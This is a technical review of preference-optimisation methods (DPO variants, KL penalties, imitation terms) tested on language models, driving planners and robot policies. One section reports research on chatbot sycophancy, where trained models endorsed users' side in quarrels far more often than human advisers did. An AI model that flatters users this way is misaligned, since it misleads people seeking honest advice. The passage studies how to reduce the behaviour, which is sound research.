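Updating the reference during training limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not necessarily how far it moves in total. Suppose each round multiplies the reference's odds of one response over another by $e^{0.1}$, or 1.11. If every round uses the previous policy as its reference, the odds grow 148-fold after 50 rounds. If the reference is instead a mixture whose log-odds are 90% the latest policy's and 10% the original's, the odds level off at $e^{0.1/(1-0.9)} = 2.7$ times their original value.

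Chen, He and colleagues prove a related result for repeated rounds of IPO, the variant of DPO with a target margin. If preferences form a consistent ranking and the reference is always the latest policy, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response. Mixing in some of the original reference prevents complete collapse, though the policy can still come close to it if updates are aggressive or most comparisons come from its own responses. If preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can oscillate. Giving the latest policy a smaller share of the mixture and using gentler updates guarantees convergence.

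They simulated these dynamics on about 5,000 preference tables built from human ratings, each covering four responses, and the results matched the theory. They did not retrain language models over many rounds, so the speed of any real collapse remains unknown. Collapse onto the top response is harmful only if variety matters or the ranking is wrong.

### Changing the divergence

Another way to alter DPO's anchor is to replace the KL divergence with a different f-divergence, which applies a generating function $f$ to the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and averages the result over the reference policy. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO shortcut works for a smooth $f$ only if the slope of $f$ goes to $-\infty$ as $\rho$ approaches zero. Their criterion for resisting displacement is that $f$ has a minimum at $\rho \geq 1$. They prove that this is necessary when the penalty covers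 only stored responses, but they do not prove that it is sufficient.

SquaredPO uses $f(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2$, which meets both conditions. Its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log\rho_w}{\rho_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log\rho_l}{\rho_l}\right)\right]$$

Pipano and colleagues describe it as DPO with an adaptive $\beta$. If the chosen response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective $\beta$ grows tenfold, which strengthens the pull back toward the reference.

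Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates after one, two and four passes through the data, and includes χPO, the chi-squared method, for comparison.

| Passes | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

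Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

SquaredPO therefore prevented the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the starting model. It used standard DPO settings, so tuning might help. The loss itself also limits improvement, since $\log\rho/\rho$ is largest at $\rho = 2.7$ and there is no benefit to raising a chosen response's $\rho$ further. For a 200-token response, reaching that value takes an average rise in probability of only 0.5% per token.

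The protection probably comes from stopping early. If the chosen response stays at its reference probability and the rejected one falls to a thousandth of its reference probability, the pair's weight at $\beta = 0.01$ is about $10^{-30}$ under SquaredPO and 0.48 under DPO. The adaptive $\beta$ also applies to the rejected response, so the loss still rewards collapse. At $\beta = 0.1$, the collapsed policy B has a SquaredPO loss of almost zero, while policy A has a loss of 0.68. Pipano and colleagues did not compare SquaredPO with DPO plus an imitation term.

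### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty altogether, as in DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. The penalty was introduced partly because a learned reward model becomes unreliable far from its training data. A program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct doesn't have that weakness. *Scaling Up RL* notes critics' argument that a model naturally moves far from its starting point when it learns to reason at length.

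An anchor can also prevent the policy from learning rare good solutions. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the good response once in a million samples. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under reverse KL gives it only 2% of the time. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises this to 99.8%, so a modest change in $\beta$ determines whether the policy learns the solution.

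The optimal policy also keeps the reference policy's faults if they don't affect the reward. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's correct answers cite an invented source and the reward depends only on correctness. By GX-Chen and colleagues' equal-reward result, the optimal policy also invents a source in 30% of its correct answers, at any $\beta$. Removing the KL penalty would not correct this fault, because correct answers earn the same reward whether their sources are real or invented. Training on an expert's answers or new comparisons could correct it.

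The experimental evidence for removing the KL penalty is mixed. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the penalty improved reasoning models. Its own experiments concern problems that a model fails to learn despite sometimes sampling a correct solution, and removing the penalty did not make those problems learnable.

Other results favour a small penalty. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the KL weight on tokens the model could predict with confidence. The average score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 26.6 with no penalty, 29.4 with a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 with a weight of 0.005. Without the penalty, the text became more repetitive and training less stable, while the model learned more slowly with the larger weight. *Scaling Up RL* also found that a KL penalty kept long training more stable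 than DAPO's other adjustments did alone.

A KL penalty may not prevent collapse when the reward itself favours it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained coding models on rewards for their own confidence, and a KL penalty slowed the collapse in response length without preventing it. Huang, Wu and colleagues saw a similar delay in collapse with a reward for correct answers, so checking answers accurately does not remove the need for some safeguard.

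ARMOR replaces the KL penalty with correct solutions sampled from the reference policy, including one in each group of responses to a problem. It also optimises a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. Training this way from the best DAPO checkpoints of two models raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 40.6 to 45.8 for one model and from 45.6 to 54.3 for the other. Adding the solutions was enough to stabilise training, but training with the mixture alone eventually failed. Because ARMOR keeps only correct solutions, it preserves the reference policy's successes but not its wrong answers, much as an imitation term on filtered responses does.

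These experiments all used reinforcement learning, which scores the policy's own responses throughout training, so a policy that drifts into nonsense loses reward even without a KL penalty. Standard DPO never scores new responses from the policy. The success of reasoning training without a KL penalty is therefore weak evidence that DPO can do without a safeguard.

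## Language-model experiments with and without the imitation term

An imitation term is a safeguard that adds little computation to DPO, because training already computes the probability of each chosen response. Researchers measure its effect by training copies of one model on the same preference pairs with and without the term, then comparing them on a test. The measured effects range from a gain of 11 percentage points to a slight loss.

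### Maths and science questions with checked answers

Pang and colleagues reported the largest gain in accuracy in 2024. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a dataset of school maths. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program checked whether the final number matched the official answer. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to make 55,000–60,000 training pairs. They ran similar experiments on the ARC science questions and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after one round of training.

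| Training | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitation of chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus imitation | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The combined loss did best on all three tests. Its lead over DPO on GSM8K and MATH is too large to be due to the chance selection of test questions, but its two-point lead on ARC could be due to chance, since that test has only 1,172 questions.

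Preference learning added more to imitation on GSM8K than on MATH. On GSM8K, the combined loss beat imitation alone by 7.9 points, so the model learned something from the incorrect solutions that it did not learn from the correct ones. On MATH, nearly all of the gain came from imitation, since the combined loss led by only 0.9 points, within the margin of error, and DPO alone brought no improvement.

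Imitating the chosen solutions before running DPO worked less well than training with both losses together. On GSM8K, DPO lowered the imitation-trained model's accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3%, and on MATH it pushed accuracy below that of the untrained model. The combined loss reached 73.1% on GSM8K whether or not the model had imitated the chosen solutions first. The imitation term therefore has to be active during preference training, when lowering the probability of rejected solutions could otherwise undo what the model has learned. Consistent with this, DPO reduced the probability of the chosen GSM8K solutions more when the model had imitated them beforehand.

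Some of the improvement may come from the model becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve. When the untrained model answered each GSM8K problem 32 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 70.7%. After one round of training with the combined loss, it scored slightly higher with a single answer per problem.

### Small gains for chat models

Tests on general chat data show smaller gains. Liu and colleagues compared the two losses on two chatbots with about 7 billion parameters each, keeping β, the learning rate and the batch size the same. They trained a version of Mistral on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and a version of Gemma on a mixed dataset of about 7,000 prompts. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 200 held-out prompts, and 150 comparisons remained after the researchers discarded unusable verdicts.

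They also used two public benchmarks. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4, with or without a correction for length.

| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, combined | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head wins | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Wins against starting model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
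| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

With 150 comparisons, a win rate of 56% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is consistent with no difference. But the combined loss led in every row for both models, which makes a small real gain more plausible.

Other training details can matter more than the imitation term. Zephyr-7B-beta, a public chatbot trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, scored 13.2% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval. The DPO model that Liu and colleagues trained with a similar recipe scored 8 points higher, about four times the gain from adding the imitation term.

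In the later experiment with the Gemma model, DPO alone left the starting model's GSM8K score unchanged at 45.3%, while the combined loss raised it to 49.9%. On easy ARC questions, the model scored 75.7% with DPO and 79.1% with the combined loss. Scores were almost the same on the harder ARC questions and the standard programming test. The public DPO version of the Gemma model scored 47.3% on GSM8K, so a different DPO run closes almost half of the gap between DPO and the combined loss on that test.

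In 2026, Yuan, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with plain DPO, with the combined loss, and with the basic form of HyPO, their method for pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly. For the combined loss, they used an imitation weight of 0.03, the best of the five they tested.

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Test pairs ranked correctly |
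|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus imitation | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The gain of 1.8 points is probably an overestimate, because it is the best of five attempts, chosen on the same benchmark used to report the result, and a score near 25% on AlpacaEval's 805 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points. The uncorrected score did not change, which suggests that the answers became shorter without winning more comparisons. In the Mistral experiment of Liu and colleagues, the uncorrected score rose more than the corrected one, so the answers probably became longer. The imitation term has no consistent effect on length across the two experiments.

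HyPO produced a larger gain than the imitation term, although nothing in its loss directly protects the probability of the chosen response. On UltraFeedback, learning from some pairs for too short a time may have limited DPO's performance more than displacement did.

A likelihood term does not guarantee a good result in a different loss either. SLiC-HF, which includes one, scored 2.7 to 11 points below DPO on the length-corrected AlpacaEval for all four models that Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested.

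### A larger effect on sycophancy

People who ask chatbots about a quarrel usually give only their own side, and the chatbots endorse their conduct more often than other people would. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B to give such endorsements less often. For each request for advice, a frozen copy of the model named three other people with a stake in the matter. The model being trained then wrote ten responses, and the frozen copy judged whether each stakeholder, including the user, could accept them. Each preference pair used a response acceptable to everyone as the chosen one and a response that at least one stakeholder could not accept as the rejected one.

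They trained models on 1,000 advice questions at six imitation weights, averaging the imitation term over tokens, and tested each model on 1,000 other questions. The endorsement rate is the share of responses siding with the user among those that take a clear side. The last column gives the share of responses in which the model spoke as a character in the user's story, for instance by complaining that its own feelings were hurt.

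| Imitation weight | Endorsement rate | Speaks as a character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |

Human advisers endorsed the user 52.7% of the time. The model trained with DPO alone did so 80.2% of the time. DPO alone appeared to have little effect, since the untrained model scored 82.6% on a separate set of questions. The researchers chose a weight of 0.5 for the imitation term, which brought the model to 57.3%, close to the human rate, while keeping role confusion rare. The drop from 80.2% to 57.3% is well outside the margin of error.

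A higher imitation weight did not always give a better model. At 0.8, the model was much more critical than people are, and one response in eight was written as the wrong speaker. Some candidate responses came from asking the model to answer as one of the stakeholders, so imitation probably taught it to copy the stakeholders' voice as well as their more critical view.

A weight that works for one set of prompts may not work for another. The researchers kept 0.5 when they trained a model on users' statements that they would do something harmful, but 26.7% of responses came from a character in the story. An extra round of training on pairs in which the preferred response was in the assistant's own voice cut the share to 4.9%. The corrected models followed instructions about as well as the original one on IFEval, a test that uses instructions a program can check.

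The imitation term may also have worked partly by making the model learn faster. In a separate set of runs at a weight of 0.5, the endorsement rate fell from 83.4% after the first pass to 70.1% after the second and 45.0% after the third. A longer run of plain DPO would show how much of the difference depends on imitation itself.

The ratio of the imitation weight, 0.5, to β is close to the ratios that Pang et al. and Yuan, Yu et al. used. For a 200-token response in the sycophancy experiment, the imitation gradient was initially about 5% as large as the DPO gradient, between the earlier estimates of 10% and 3% for those two studies.

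### Agents and released models

Researchers have also used the combined loss to train agents, which take many steps to complete a task. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten kinds of task that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Wordle and a single-player version of Battleship. The model usually made 20 attempts at each task. In each pair, the chosen attempt succeeded in the fewest turns, and the rejected one failed or took substantially longer. The loss counted only the agent's own words, so that training would not teach it to predict the environment's replies.

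Tajwar and colleagues first trained a model to imitate 17,181 attempts, then trained it on 5,260 preference pairs using DPO plus an imitation term with a weight of 1. They added the term because of evidence that DPO can make preferred behaviour less likely. The average success rate rose by 47% of its original value. In one test, they left out a task in which the agent has to identify the best of several gambling machines. Training on the other nine tasks still raised success on the omitted task from 42.25% to 62.25%. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

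These comparisons are with the model before training, so they do not isolate the effect of the imitation term. They do show that training with the combined loss can produce skills that carry over to new tasks, which would be unlikely if the model had only memorised the chosen attempts.

Developers have not settled on one recipe for released models. Cho and colleagues name Nemotron-4 340B, a large open model that Nvidia released in 2024, as an early example of DPO with an added imitation loss. The public Zephyr chatbots used DPO without one. SimPO, another popular method, uses neither an imitation term nor a reference policy. In Yuan, Yu and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3-8B, it scored 30.7% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval, compared with 24.3% for DPO. Developers who want a better chatbot therefore have alternatives that have produced larger gains than the imitation term on the same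 data.

### Limiting the push against rejected responses

Bounded-DPO limits how much training can lower the loss by suppressing the rejected response, instead of adding a pull towards the chosen one. If its mixture weights the current and reference probabilities equally, eliminating the rejected response adds at most $\log 2 = 0.69$ to the margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659, and any further reduction has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

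This is enough to rank the earlier example policies correctly. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the Bounded-DPO loss is 0.627 for policy C, 0.659 for policy A, 0.693 for the untrained reference policy and 0.777 for the collapsed policy B.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it with one of four losses. They used UltraInteract, a dataset that pairs correct with incorrect reasoning, for the maths models and UltraFeedback for the others.

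| Test | DPO | DPO plus imitation | DPO-Positive | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 0.5 billion | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, 7 billion | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first in every row and beat DPO at every mixture of current and reference probabilities they tried. The evidence that it is better than the combined loss is weak. They ran each configuration once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so leads of about one point could easily be chance. The three-point lead on GSM8K is larger but still within the margin of error for two separate scores. Their results do show that a loss can raise the probability of chosen responses without an imitation term. In their long run on a small sample of UltraFeedback, Bounded-DPO did this while suppressing the rejected responses.

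DPO-Shift (2025) weakens the push against the rejected response without capping it. It multiplies the rejected response's part of the margin by a factor $f$ below 1, so each training step moves along $g_w - f g_l$ instead of $g_w - g_l$. In the earlier example of entangled gradients, the chosen gradient has squared norm 1 and its inner product with the rejected gradient is 1.5, so the chosen response gains probability when $f$ is below 0.67.

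A fixed factor leaves some of DPO's bad rankings unchanged. At $f = 0.5$, the collapsed policy B has a lower loss than policy A, and the order changes only when $f$ falls below 0.43. Even then, a policy can offset a less likely chosen response by suppressing the rejected one enough. Bounded-DPO prevents this by limiting how much suppression can lower the loss. With a small $f$, training also separates the two responses less strongly, which could matter if the rejected response is harmful.

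### Fresh pairs from the current policy

Another remedy is to sample new pairs from the current policy in each round, so that training targets mistakes the policy makes. Pang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a model trained on the combined loss. Training once on twice as many pairs raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round, in which the improved model wrote new solutions, raised it from 73.1% to 78.0%. The third and fourth rounds reached 81.1% and 81.6%.

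The imitation term was still needed in these experiments, even with fresh pairs. Plain DPO trained on the same self-generated solutions in the first round, but it lowered the probability of the correct ones and finished 11 points behind the version with the term. The pairs match the policy only at the start of a round, because the policy then changes while the pairs stay fixed. Pang and colleagues did not run later rounds without the term, so their results do not show whether frequent resampling could replace it.

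This source of data can also run out. As the model improved on ARC, it gave wrong answers to fewer questions, and the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third. For the later GSM8K rounds, Pang and colleagues made sampling more random to try to get enough wrong answers.

Preference pairs made from the model's own samples can still be poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues sampled ten responses to each advice question from Qwen3-8B and marked as preferred those that took the same side as a human adviser had taken. By the third pass, the trained model's margin had the right sign for every training pair, and the average DPO loss was down to 0.0004. On new questions, the model endorsed the user 89.4% of the time, which was no better than the 82.6% before training and far from the human rate of about half.

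Adding an imitation term at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6 gave worse results than DPO alone in this experiment. At a DPO loss of 0.0004, the DPO gradient is less than a thousandth of its initial strength, so any imitation term would have dominated the third pass. By then the model had probably learned the particular questions instead of when to disagree in general, and imitating the same responses for longer would not correct that.

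### Better models with less likely chosen responses

A model can improve even as the chosen responses become less likely. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, DPO made the correct GSM8K solutions less likely, yet accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8%. On MATH, the chosen solutions became slightly more likely under DPO, but accuracy did not improve. Liu and colleagues found that the chosen responses became less likely throughout DPO training, but the resulting Mistral chatbot won 77.3% of comparisons with its starting model, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.09 to 7.28.

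One reason is that the probability of a long response is the probability of one exact wording. Suppose a policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 70%, and training lowers this to 63%. The complete answer becomes 1.4 billion times less likely, because $0.9^{200}$ is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. The model may have moved to other wordings that are just as good, or to worse answers, and we can't tell which from this number alone. Similarly, with the filtered refusal data described earlier, the model refused more often even though the recorded refusals had become less likely.

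A rise in the chosen responses' probability does not guarantee quality either. Imitating correct GSM8K solutions made them more likely but also raised the probability of incorrect ones, and accuracy stayed 8 points below that of the combined loss. In the sycophancy experiments, the models trained with the most imitation exceeded the human rate and confused their role. Developers therefore have to sample new responses and judge them, though the probabilities of the training pairs can help explain a bad result.

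### Whether checked answers explain the larger gains

The imitation term helped a lot on GSM8K and MATH, where a program had checked the chosen answers, but only a little on chat benchmarks, where the chosen response was only preferred to the rejected one. This is expected because displacement does the most harm when few answers are correct, and imitation is safest when the chosen answer is known to be good.

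The three experiments of Pang and colleagues fit a simple version of this explanation, in which the imitation term helps more when the chosen answers are better worth imitating. Imitation alone improved the untrained model by 9.6 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC. Adding the term to DPO improved its results by 11.3, 5.3 and 2.0 points, respectively. The gain was smallest on ARC, where the chosen answers were least reliable because the model could reason badly and still pick the right option by luck.

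Other results fit less well. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the term slightly lowered the GSM8K score, even though UltraInteract also contains correct solutions. They had already trained their model to imitate the chosen responses before preference training, which may have left less to gain, but Pang and colleagues found that prior imitation did not replace the joint loss. Liu and colleagues measured a maths improvement after training on general preference data, and the large effect on sycophancy came from a task with no correct answers to check.

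The differences in effect might instead be explained by who wrote the responses. Pang et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. saw their largest effects with pairs that the model had written itself, whereas the small effects in chat came mostly from pairs written by other models. Pang et al. doubt whether the imitation term is necessary for pairs from other models. However, the failed experiment with human advisers' verdicts counts against this explanation too, because its pairs also came from the model being trained. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to use one set of maths problems and vary independently who wrote the solutions and how accurately they were checked.

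## Driving and robot-control experiments

During preference training, a driving planner that outputs coordinates can drift to speeds no vehicle could reach, which a simple physical check detects. When a language model drifts, someone has to judge how bad its text is. Driving data are also good to imitate because they often record what a human did in the same scene. Robot data may come from a mediocre policy, in which case imitating them preserves that policy's failures.

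### The collapse of the Kashiwa planner

Li and colleagues studied a planner that is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a path remains. It plans eight seconds ahead, with ten points per second. Each preference pair compared a recorded human drive with a path from a version of the planner trained directly on a reward. Those versions tended to drive jerkily. The human path also had to pass the driver-like part of the driving-quality check, and 86% of candidate pairs qualified. The researchers set aside 745 of their 3,722 scenes and tested on 500 of those. The table shows the share of test scenes in which each planner's path failed each part of the check.

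| Training | Hard safety | Driver-like conduct | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0% | 97.2% | 0.8% |
| DPO alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO plus imitation, weight 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 3.8% |
| DPO plus imitation, weight 0.5, with SAM | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, trained for longer on more pairs | 0% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Reward training | 0% | 99.0% | 81.4% |

The planner trained with DPO alone had an average predicted speed of 46.6 metres per second. Its median jerk was 3,627 metres per second cubed, compared with 0.8 for the original planner. The collapse occurred with every random seed the researchers tried.

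Li and colleagues report that about half of the plans were still uncomfortable at the lowest imitation weight, 0.1, but only 0–13% of scenes had comfort failures at weights of 0.5 or more, depending on the other settings. The failure rate was 28.8% in one run with imitation that scaled up the adapter's effect on the planner.

The sweep of 29 configurations cannot show which weight is best, because changing only the random seed moved the comfort result by up to 30 percentage points. The source of the rejected paths also seemed to matter. Pairs from one reward-trained planner led to comfort failures in 3.3% of scenes and pairs from another in 40%, but this gap is only slightly larger than the variation between seeds. The collapse without imitation is much too large and consistent to be the result of seed variation.

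The best run used both imitation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) as safeguards. SAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point for the training step. This favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, but nearly doubles the training time. Li and colleagues found SAM the most effective single regulariser in their sweep.

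Nearly every plan fails the driver-like part of the check, so that part cannot be used to rank these planners. Although every human path used as a chosen example had passed it, imitating those paths did not make the plans driver-like by this standard.

### What the preferences added

The Kashiwa results show that imitation kept DPO from making the planner worse, but they don't show that DPO improved it. Li and colleagues report no run with imitation alone, which would isolate the effect of the preference pairs. The original planner already passed the hard-safety check in every scene and failed the comfort check in only four. The best run combining DPO and imitation had no comfort failures, but a difference of four scenes could easily be chance, especially since this run was the best of 29 configurations.

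The perfect hard-safety score is also weak evidence about collisions, because the researchers found no other active road user in any of the 400 Kashiwa scenes they sampled. They therefore inserted an artificial car into the scenes, using 54 scripted hazards, and measured how often each planner's path hit it.

| Planner | Car cuts in | Car ahead leaves the lane | Car ahead brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
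| Original | 17.0% | 0.2% | 48.0% |
| Reward training | 39.8% | 4.5% | 67.0% |
| DPO plus imitation, with SAM | 18.5% | 1.0% | 53.5% |
| The same, plus 500 hazard pairs | 17.1% | 0% | 51.1% |

The combined loss avoided the damage that reward training caused, but the planner trained with it collided slightly more often than the original in all three kinds of hazard. To improve it, Li and colleagues made new preference pairs from the scripted hazards. The rejected path was the planner's own plan when it collided or came within two seconds of a collision, and the chosen path was a calculated response, such as braking. Adding 500 of these pairs lowered the collision rate for cut-ins to the original planner's level. The rate for braking cars stayed higher than the original's, probably because the calculated paths braked at no more than 4 metres per second squared, while the car ahead braked at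 9.8. The imitation term also trained the planner to copy the calculated paths, so the experiment does not show which loss produced the improvement.

*VL-DPO* includes an imitation-only run. It fine-tuned a pretrained planner on 2,037 Waymo driving scenes and tested it on 479 others. For each training scene, the planner produced 12 paths, and a vision-language model chose the best one. Pairing that path with each of the other 11 gave 11 preference pairs. The imitation target was a different path, the one human raters had scored highest. In the table, the rating measures how well the planner's paths match those that people scored from 0 to 10, and the error is the average distance from the top-rated human path over five seconds.

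| Training | Rating | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Preferences alone | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation alone | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation plus model-chosen pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |
| Imitation plus human-ranked pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |

Training on preference pairs raised the rating by 0.15 on its own and by 0.32 when added to imitation. It made the paths less accurate on its own but more accurate alongside imitation. The pairs therefore seem to have contributed something that imitation did not, and imitation seems to have prevented the loss of accuracy. The researchers suggest that imitation teaches the planner what to do, while the pairs teach it what to avoid. They give no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be noise.

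The runs also differ in both their loss and their training data. The imitation runs used human paths, while the preference-only run used no human data in fine-tuning. The paths that the vision-language model picked scored only slightly higher than the planner's own most likely ones (7.30 compared with 7.23), so a planner trained only to imitate them would probably have gained little. The larger gain from imitation may therefore come from the human paths being better examples.

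The researchers also used the vision-language model without preference pairs. They trained a planner by imitation and gave it the model's recommended manoeuvre, such as a left turn, as an extra input. This planner had a rating of 8.06 and an error of 2.72 metres, close to the results with preference pairs. However, it needs the vision-language model while driving, and the preference-trained planner needs it only to prepare the training data.

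Preference training alone did not make the policy collapse in *VL-DPO*. The planner builds a path from a finite set of small movements, which limits how far the vehicle can move at each step.

### Imitation first, preferences afterwards

In the school maths experiments described earlier, imitating good solutions before DPO worked much less well than training on both losses together. Driving researchers have had more success with training in stages. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner on moments when an expert had to take over. The expert was a rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the traffic, which ran alongside the planner in a driving simulator. It took control for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed sharply from the planner's. The planner first learned to imitate a mixture of these takeovers and its original demonstrations.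 A preference loss then favoured the expert's action over the planner's own.

The researchers tested each stage alone and both together on 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, and the success rate is the share of routes the car completed on time without a violation.

| Training after the initial imitation | Driving score | Success rate |
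|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| Imitation of takeovers | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Preferences | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| Imitation of takeovers, then preferences | 65.9 | 34.9% |

Using both stages gave the best result, but it beat using preferences alone by only about four routes, well within the margin of error. Repeating the process with new takeovers helped more. After four rounds, the driving score was 71.4 and the success rate was 40.8%.

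The preference-only version improved even though its loss, a version of SimPO, has neither an imitation term nor a reference policy. One reason it did not collapse is that the planner can only choose from 4,096 fixed trajectories and a small set of throttle, brake and steering values, so it cannot choose an impossible speed.

Another reason is that Liu, Gao and colleagues update the rejected action during training so it is always the planner's current top-ranked action. If an unjudged action becomes top-ranked, it becomes the rejected action, and training pushes it down. The loss reaches zero only when the expert's action is top-ranked. This removes much of the freedom that allowed the earlier policy B to collapse, but it requires an expert action for every situation in the preference data.

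After both stages, the planner still tended to remain stationary after a stop, so Liu, Gao and colleagues kept a fixed rule that applies the throttle for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before the takeover training, this rule had cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 28.8% to 14.3% but left the success rate almost unchanged.

Shang and colleagues used imitation both before and during preference training. Their planner assigns probabilities to 8,192 trajectories, obtained by clustering human driving. They first trained it to match a target distribution that favoured trajectories that were close to the human's path and had high NAVSIM scores. They then trained it with DPO for 10 epochs, keeping the first-stage loss and using an explicit KL penalty to limit drift.

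| Training | Overall NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 82.5 |
| Simulator score only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO on best and worst candidates | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO with unsafe paths close to the human's | 90.0 |

Including human similarity in the target raised the simulator score by 1.6 points, even though it had only a tenth of the simulator score's weight. DPO then added up to 1.2 points. Shang and colleagues did not test DPO without the first-stage loss or the KL penalty, so their results do not show whether either was necessary. They also used the same score to create the preference pairs and to evaluate the planner, which may overstate the improvement in driving.

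Limiting a planner to a fixed list of human-like trajectories can partly replace an imitation loss. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a planner without showing it the human path for any scene. The planner chooses among 16,384 trajectories clustered from recorded driving, and training uses a rule-based score for every one. On a test of rare and dangerous situations, it scored 2.8 to 3.8 points higher than a strong planner trained partly by imitation. Because every option is scored, training cannot shift probability to an unscored trajectory. The planner can still choose badly, but only among paths that resemble real driving.

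Keeping a planner close to an imitation-trained policy can also limit its improvement. In *SoftCTRL*, Huynh and Nguyen (2024) trained driving policies by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards such a policy. They warn that this penalty can make the planner over-conservative, meaning too close to the imitated policy. They added a term that rewards variety in the planner's actions, and the resulting policy had 17% fewer failures than imitation alone and 41% fewer than reinforcement learning alone.

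### Robot arms and simulated walkers

The clearest evidence that imitation must continue during preference training comes from simulated robots. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) first trained diffusion policies to imitate a dataset of robot behaviour, then compared three losses for training them on pairs of short segments from that dataset. One loss compared the two segments without a reference or anchor, one was a form of DPO with a reference policy, and one added continued imitation of the dataset. The table shows how much each policy's performance changed during preference training, as a percentage of its starting value.

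| Task | No anchor | DPO with a reference | Preferences plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | −42% | +22% | +40% |
| Open a drawer | −74% | +7% | +47% |
| Press a button | −100% | +61% | +59% |
| Walker | −95% | −89% | +75% |
| Hopper | −98% | −34% | +65% |
| Half-cheetah | −101% | −45% | +15% |

All three versions started from a policy trained by imitation, but this did not protect the two that then stopped imitating. The version without an anchor lost 42–101% of its performance. The version with a reference policy improved at the three robot-arm tasks but failed at the three walking and running tasks. Only the version that continued imitation improved at all six tasks.

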